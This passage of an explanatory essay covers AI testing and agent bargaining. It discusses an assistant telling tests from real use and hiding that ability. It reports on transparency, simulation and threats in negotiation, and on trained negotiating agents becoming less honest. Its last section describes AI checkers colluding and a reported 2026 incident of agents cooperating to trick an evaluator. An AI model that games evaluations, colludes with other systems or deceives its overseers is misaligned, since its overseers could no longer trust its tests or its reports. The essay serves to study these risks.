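Testers can try to make tests more realistic, or they can restrict real use until it looks like a test. If an assistant gains nothing from honesty, Alice gets the full benefit of 3,000 tests only if she keeps the chance that it recognizes the real transfer as real below about 1 in 3,000.

Evaluators can build realistic tests by taking real conversations and having the model under test rewrite the latest replies. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that produced the original conversation remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. These traces affected how test-like the conversation seemed to other models. For a new decision, there may also be no real conversation to adapt.

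Restricting real use looks more promising for Alice. She could disconnect the assistant from the internet and give it every transfer, practice or real, on the same short form with the amount hidden. She would have to show that nothing about the real form, including its timing and wording, could reveal that the transfer was real. She couldn't settle this by asking the assistant whether it could tell, since a dishonest one could pretend that it couldn't. She could ask other models to try to tell real transfers from practice ones, but their failure would not prove that this assistant would fail.

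If she succeeded, the 3/n bound would apply to the real transfer. This reply comes closest to certifying the assistant's whole decision, though it still leaves a small probability of theft. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* leaves open whether more capable AI will help testers build convincing tests faster than it learns to recognise them as tests.

### Formally verifying a narrow component

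A formal proof covers every input its assumptions allow, including inputs no tester thought of, so it holds even if the AI can recognise a test. Proving anything useful about a large neural network is very difficult, but the proof can instead cover a small program that limits what the network can do.

For example, Alice could put a payment program between the assistant and her bank account. The program would send money only to the trust's account number, which she had entered herself. A proof that the program does this for every possible instruction would rule out direct theft, however dishonest the assistant was.

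She would still have to show that the assistant had no other route to the money, that the computer ran the program she had verified, and that the account belonged to her trust. Even then, a proof like this can certify a limit on the harm, but it can't show whether the assistant chose good terms for the trust.

This approach works only when someone can state the harm as a precise rule. In the dataset exchange, a verified program could ensure that neither firm receives a file until both have sent one. It could check each file's format and size, but usually not whether the data are true.

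### Turning one large decision into many small ones

Alice could also change the decision by having the assistant move the $100 million in 1,000 transfers of $100,000, and confirming that each has arrived before allowing the next. If she stops after the first theft, she can lose at most $100,000, the same amount she stands to save in total. She then needs to be only about 50% sure that the assistant is honest, instead of 99.9%.

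The assistant gains little by waiting to steal. If it behaves well until the final transfer and then steals the money, Alice will already have saved $99,900, so she ends up about $100 worse off than if she had used the bank.

For this to work, she has to notice each theft before the next transfer, and the assistant must not keep control of money it has already moved. Otherwise it could wait until the whole $100 million was within reach. She also has to detect small thefts, since an assistant that took $200 from every transfer unnoticed would cost her $200,000.

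The two firms could divide their dataset exchange in a similar way, sending 1% of the data at a time and stopping if any part is worthless. But if checking each part takes months, the exchange may take years. Some decisions can't be divided at all. If the pieces of a trade secret become valuable only when the last one is revealed, a company can't limit its risk by revealing them one at a time. It also can't undo a merger after a trial week.

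If a decision can be divided into smaller ones, current inspections may be accurate enough to support those. A verified payment program could enforce the schedule by withholding each $100,000 until the trust had confirmed the previous payment, so Alice's protection would not depend on the assistant agreeing to stop.

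## Who can lose when AI agents are transparent in bargaining?

Either side can lose, and so can people who take no part in the deal. An inspection that shows whether an agent is honest may also show its reservation price, the worst terms it would still accept. A partner who knows this price can take most of the gain from the deal. But transparency can favour the inspected agent if it can commit to a tough position before the inspection.

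### A sale with a hidden or visible value

Suppose a buyer's AI agent is negotiating for a software licence that costs the seller nothing to supply. The licence is worth between 0 and 100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. The seller names one price, and the buyer's agent accepts or rejects it.

If the seller can't see the buyer's value, a price of p sells with probability (100 − p)/100 and brings in p(100 − p)/100 on average. This average is highest when p is 50, where the seller makes a sale half the time and averages 25. Buyers who accept that price have values between 50 and 100, so they gain 25 on average, or 12.5 averaged over all buyers. If the seller can see the value, it asks for just under the value and always makes a sale.

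| | Value hidden | Value visible |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale | 50% | 100% |
| Seller's average gain | 25 | 50 |
| Buyer's average gain | 12.5 | 0 |
| Total | 37.5 | 50 |

Transparency raises the total because buyers with values below 50 now get a licence. But the seller takes all of the increase, along with everything the buyer used to gain.

How much the buyer loses depends on who makes the offer. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) consider a version in which chance decides who that is. When the buyer makes the offer, it can offer almost nothing and the seller will accept, so a visible value does the buyer no harm. If each side makes the offer half the time, visibility lowers the buyer's average gain only from 31.25 to 25.

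### Rehearsing offers against a copy

The seller can find the buyer's value even if the buyer's agent never states it. With the agent's weights and instructions, the seller can run a copy, try a price, reset the copy and try another. If the agent accepts any price below its value, each trial can halve the range of possible values, so seven trials narrow a range of 100 to less than 1. The seller then makes a single offer in the real negotiation.

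Keeping the instructions secret may not hide the buyer's ceiling. The seller can run the model with a ceiling of 40, then 50, then 60, and record the opening offer each time. If the model always opens at 40% of its ceiling, a real opening offer of 24 reveals a ceiling of 60. The agent could open with the same offer whatever its ceiling, but its later concessions might still reveal the ceiling.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the ability to simulate the other player can help only the simulator. In one of their examples, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to N. The player open to simulation loses 1 if the numbers match and gains 1 if they don't. If N is 10 and there is no simulation, that player gains 0.8 on average. If simulation is free and reveals the exact number, that player loses 1 every time.

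Something similar already happens in blockchain markets. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes traders who delegate their decisions to small programs called transactions. The operator who orders the transactions can simulate them first, then insert its own trade just before or after someone else's to take part of the value. An auctioneer can do much the same in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 80 and 50, the winner should pay 50, but an auctioneer who has seen both can raise the price to 79 with a fake bid.

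A trusted intermediary could test the buyer's agent for honesty and report only the result, so the seller never gets a copy to practice against. Sun and colleagues expect agents with private or commercially valuable parameters to use intermediaries for this reason. But they warn that an intermediary could take bribes to misreport what it saw, with little risk of being caught, because no single agent would have evidence of the cheating.

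### Inspectors can lose too

In the sale, the seller gains from seeing more. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a game in which the player who can simulate the other ends up worse off. The inspector's payoff is listed first.

| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Inspector plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the partner does better by choosing left whatever the inspector does. The inspector expects this and chooses down, so the inspector gets 2 and the partner gets 1.

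Now suppose the inspector always simulates the partner and picks its best response. If the partner plays left, the inspector still plays down and the partner gets 1. If the partner plays right, the inspector plays up, because that gives it 1 instead of 0, and the partner gets 2. The partner therefore plays right, and the inspector's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

The inspector can't avoid this loss by ignoring what it sees, because playing up is its best response once the partner has chosen right. It would have to convince the partner in advance that it won't look. Like the no-deal equilibrium in Alice's game, the original outcome is fragile when simulation is free and disappears if someone pays the inspector to simulate. So a simulation subsidy, which would make Alice's deal with Bobble more secure, would hurt the inspector here.

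Bargaining over a fixed sum can work the same way. Suppose two agents are dividing $100. Each demands either $30 or $70 and gets what it demanded, unless the demands total more than $100, and then both get nothing. If neither can see the other's demand, there is an equilibrium in which each demands $70 with probability 4/7. The deal then fails about a third of the time, and each agent averages $30. If one agent's demand is visible and the other always reads it before choosing, the visible agent demands $70 and the other accepts $30.

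Every deal now succeeds, but the visible agent takes all the extra gain. Kovařík and colleagues find that in games of this type, such as Chicken, subsidised simulation removes the equilibrium that favours the inspector. Whether this leaves the inspector worse off depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached.

The visible party loses in the sale because the seller sees a value that the buyer did not choose. In the division of the $100, the visible agent wins because it chose its demand knowing that the inspector would read it. AI agents blur this distinction, because an owner can write any ceiling into an agent's instructions. A buyer who values the licence at 80 could set a ceiling of 10. If the seller reads the ceiling and believes the owner will not change it, the seller can do no better than ask for 10.

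Transparency can also hurt both sides. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two players consider starting a business that would earn each of them 100. The second player would keep its share in an account protected by a four-letter password, with 456,976 possibilities. If the first player guessed the password correctly, it would steal the money and end up with 200, leaving the second with −10. A wrong guess would send the first player to jail, with a payoff of −999. Without simulation, guessing isn't worth the risk, so they start the business and both gain. If the first player can cheaply simulate the second's choice of password, it will steal the money. The second player expects this and declines, so both get nothing.

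### Threats and the race to commit

Readable commitments make both promises and threats more believable. Suppose an agent threatens to publish a firm's customer data unless the firm pays it 50. Publication would cost the firm 100 and the agent 10. If the firm refuses, the agent gains nothing by publishing, so the firm has good reason to doubt the threat and refuse. But if the firm can read the agent's program and sees that the agent will publish unless paid, the firm is better off paying 50 than losing 100.

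The firm could protect itself with a readable program that never pays. If the agent reads that program before committing to the threat, it has no reason to threaten, since it would only lose 10 by following through. Each side therefore wants to commit first and have the other see it. If both commit before either has read the other's program, the agent publishes the data and both lose.

Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to compete for this position. They cite experiments in which agents learned to propose contracts to one another, and one agent sometimes kept nearly all the gain from cooperating. They suggest that a deployed agent might flood a communication network with traffic to stop a mediator from seeing its rivals' commitments.

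If an agent refused to read other agents' programs, those agents would have less reason to commit to threats against it. But it would also miss any promises in those programs, and it could not be the kind of conditional cooperator that program equilibria rely on.

A readable agent can also lose by being too forgiving. Critch and colleagues prove that CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, never exploits another program, yet the stricter DUPOC exploits it. Duclaux and colleagues find the same weakness in a population of programs that always cooperate, which three other programs in their library can invade by exploiting it. Against a population of DUPOCs, no program in the library does better than DUPOC itself.

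### Revealing part of the truth

The buyer in the sale might be able to prove that its value is at most 50 without revealing the exact value. The effect of this proof depends on what the seller infers from the part the buyer leaves out.

In the classic analysis, which Ali and colleagues trace to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, the ability to prove facts leads everyone to reveal everything. If the owners of used cars can prove how good their cars are, the owner of the best car will do so. Buyers then assume that a car without proof is not the best, so the owner of the second-best car has a reason to provide proof too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the owner of the worst car has nothing to gain by proving its quality. Unravelling could also happen with inspections for honesty, since a firm with an honest agent would want to show that the agent is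 honest, and partners might then take another firm's refusal as a bad sign.

A buyer's value is different, because a buyer who proves it exactly has to pay all of it. But the ability to prove values can hurt buyers even if they are free to stay silent. Suppose the seller assumes that a buyer who proves only a range has the highest value in that range. A silent buyer then faces a price of 100, so it does no better than one who reveals everything. In one equilibrium, all buyers reveal their exact values and gain nothing, although they would gain 12.5 on average if nobody could prove anything.

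In other equilibria, partial proofs help both sides. Suppose sellers expect each buyer to prove whether its value is above or below 50, and respond to any other message with the same suspicion as before. For buyers in the upper half, the seller's best price is 50, and all of them buy. For buyers in the lower half, the best price is 25, and half of them buy. A buyer with a value of 80 can't prove that its value is below 50, and if it proved instead that its value was between 50 and 80, the seller would charge 80.

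| What buyers prove | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Whether the value is above or below 50 | 31.3 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| The same, with the lowest range halved again and again | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50 |
| The exact value | 50 | 0 | 50 |

In the third row, buyers with values below 50 also prove whether their value is above or below 25, those below 25 prove whether it is above or below 12.5, and so on. The seller always asks for the lowest value in the range the buyer has proved, so every buyer gets a licence.

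Ali and colleagues prove a much more general result. For this sale, it implies that any outcome in which the seller averages at least 25, the buyer doesn't lose and the total is at most 50 has an equilibrium arbitrarily close to it. The buyer's average gain could therefore be anything from zero to about 25. The amount depends on how sellers interpret partial proofs, which a buyer's agent cannot decide by itself.

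A zero-knowledge proof could supply this kind of partial evidence. It shows that a statement is true, for example that the ceiling in an agent's instructions is at most 50, without revealing anything else. According to Sun and colleagues, cryptographic proofs of a neural network's computation worked in 2023 for models about the size of GPT-2 and took 10 to 20 times the usual computing time. FlashProve now works on far larger models.

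But a proof about an agent's instructions doesn't show what the licence is worth to the owner. An owner who values it at 80 may have set the ceiling at 50. The proof then works as a commitment to pay no more than 50, and the seller learns little about the true value.

### Disclosure that depends on the other program

Another approach is for the buyer's program to disclose the buyer's value only if the seller's program will then charge half of it. A buyer with a value of 80 would pay 40. Every buyer would get a licence, and the seller would earn 25 on average, the same as when values are hidden. No buyer would do worse than before, even one with a value of 100, who would pay 50 either way. If buyers with values below 50 paid slightly more than half, the seller would gain too.

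*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) develops the theory of such programs. In its main example, two countries are on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 offers to share it, and country 2 either accepts or fights. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak army wins 20% of the time, a strong one wins 80% of the time, and each side loses a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. Country 2 then accepts only a share above 10% if its army is weak, or above 70% if its army is strong. If country 1 thinks there is only a 10% chance that the army is strong, its best offer is about 10%, and a strong country 2 will fight.

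If a strong country 2 let inspectors see its army, they would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and country 1 could attack there. Country 1 would offer no more than the 70% needed to prevent a war, so country 2 would gain nothing to make up for the risk, and it therefore keeps the inspectors out and fights.

Conditional disclosure can prevent this war. Country 2 could write its program to reveal everything only if country 1's program will not exploit the weak point and will offer 80% if country 2's army is strong. Country 2 then gets 80% instead of the 70% it would average from fighting, and country 1 keeps 20% instead of 10%.

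DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for programs that choose, based on the other programs, both what to do and whether to disclose their private information. These programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player, whatever its private information, an expected payoff at least as high as it could get if the others punished it while hiding their own information. When players can't verify each other's information, the outcome must also give no player a reason to misrepresent its own. This requirement can prevent efficient bargaining. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that when a buyer and a seller both have private values, voluntary bargaining generally can't guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

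The simplest programs that achieve this disclose only to the exact programs they expect. DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot, so that a program discloses its information and plays its part if a simulation shows that the others will do the same. As in the original, it also does so unconditionally with a small probability ε. If ε is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

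The assumptions are even more demanding than those of ordinary program games, because the players must also be able to verify whatever the programs disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that present AI systems and human institutions are neither transparent enough nor able to make such commitments. Developers who train their agents separately may also be unable to interpret each other's commitments. The programs must also be designed for compatible outcomes. If the buyer's program accepts only a price of half its value and the seller's accepts only 60%, the buyer discloses nothing.

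Sharing an agent's code may also reveal the private information it is meant to protect. One remedy DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest is to separate the part of the agent that sets its strategy from the part that holds private information, and share only the first. Another is to put copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can read each other in full but can report only their programs' decisions. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. The deal itself can still reveal private information. A seller who charges half the buyer's value and receives 40 knows that the value was 80, and may remember this at the next sale.

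### What AI agents do with a partner's secrets

AI agents already bargain on people's behalf. In December 2025, about 70 people let Claude agents buy and sell goods for them in an Anthropic experiment called Project Deal, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) cite this as a reason to study how much agents should know about each other. They tested ten models, usually pairing each with copies of itself, and told every agent to maximise its own gain.

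In one game, a buyer and a seller took turns making offers for a single item. With only two messages, one side made an offer and the other accepted or rejected it, as in the licence sale. When GPT-5.1 played a seller who moved first, it took 68.8% of the gain if it knew only that a profitable deal existed, and 97.3% if both sides knew each other's exact reservation prices, close to the 100% that theory predicts. When the seller moved second, its share fell from 27.4% to 0.4% with the same change in information. Longer negotiations usually led to more even splits, but Grok 4.7 sellers who moved first still took 98.7% with up to six messages.

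Transparency always raises the total in the licence sale, but it often lowered the total in the other two games. In the trading game, two agents exchanged two types of resource. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. The table compares agents that knew the exact values with agents that knew only how the other agent ranked the resources, in the trading game, or where each trader ranked, in the auction.

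| Game and model | Gain achieved with rankings | Gain achieved with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auction went badly because agents on both sides tried to use what they knew. Sellers raised their prices and buyers lowered their bids, which prevented many trades that would have benefited both sides. In the trading game, GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that increased its own gain but reduced its partner's by a larger amount. Exact values were more useful when the agents had ten resources to trade, because good exchanges were harder to find. They also worked well when given to a mediator that tried to maximise the total gain. In markets where direct negotiation went better with rankings,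 such a mediator came close to the best possible result.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), when only one of two bargaining agents knew the other's reservation price, the uninformed agent usually did better. The pairs bargained over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap, and five models each played both roles. In every round the two sides submitted offers and messages at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's offer reached the seller's. Theory predicts that an informed agent will take most of the gain, but the uninformed agents took between 58% and 70% of it.

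The offers suggest why. In about two thirds of trials, uninformed agents opened with a price the other side could not accept, because they did not know its limit. Informed agents made less demanding opening offers and conceded more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Thomas Schelling's remark that weakness can be strength in bargaining, since ignorance works like a commitment to a tough position. Informed agents often misled their partners about their own limits, but this did not get them better prices.

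A transparent buyer should not rely on this. The agents always knew that some deal was possible, and each model played only against itself. A seller who rehearses offers against a copy of the buyer's agent doesn't depend on its own agent's bargaining skill. Training can also make agents more aggressive. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible in one role, it got better prices and became less honest. In one case an untrained buyer paid the trained seller more, on average, than the goods were worth to the buyer. When they trained both sides together, the agents closed fewer deals and the total gain fell.

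Secrecy can also hurt bargainers by delaying agreement. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer had private information about demand. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took almost three rounds on average, and they lost 21% to 34% of the possible gain to the delay. Ideal bargainers with the same secret would have needed only 1.25 rounds, so most of the delay came from how the models negotiated, and revealing the secret might not have removed that part.

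### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Two agents that read each other may cooperate against their customers. Suppose a second seller offers the same licence. If the sellers compete, each undercuts the other until the price is close to zero, and customers gain 50 on average. Now suppose each seller publishes a pricing program that charges 50 if the other program is identical and zero if it isn't. Neither seller can gain by switching programs, so the price stays at 50. The sellers share an average of 25 per customer, and customers' average gain falls to 12.5. Customers lose 37.5 on average, more than the sellers gain, because half the customers no longer buy.

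The people who oversee AI agents can lose in a similar way. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another's work or argue against it, and Duclaux and colleagues point out that these methods fail if the two systems collude. Cooperation in their experiments represents this kind of collusion, so the transparency that made it possible would help the agents deceive their overseers.

They also cite reports on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which seemed to be against their individual interests. The reports suggest that a designer can't rely on self-interest to keep agents from colluding, though they don't show that the agents cooperated because they could inspect each other.

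Duclaux and colleagues suggest treating what agents know about each other as a design choice. A company could let human auditors read both agents while preventing the agents from reading each other. Keeping the agents opaque to each other would be difficult if both ran on the same model, because each could predict the other by working out what it would do in the other's place.
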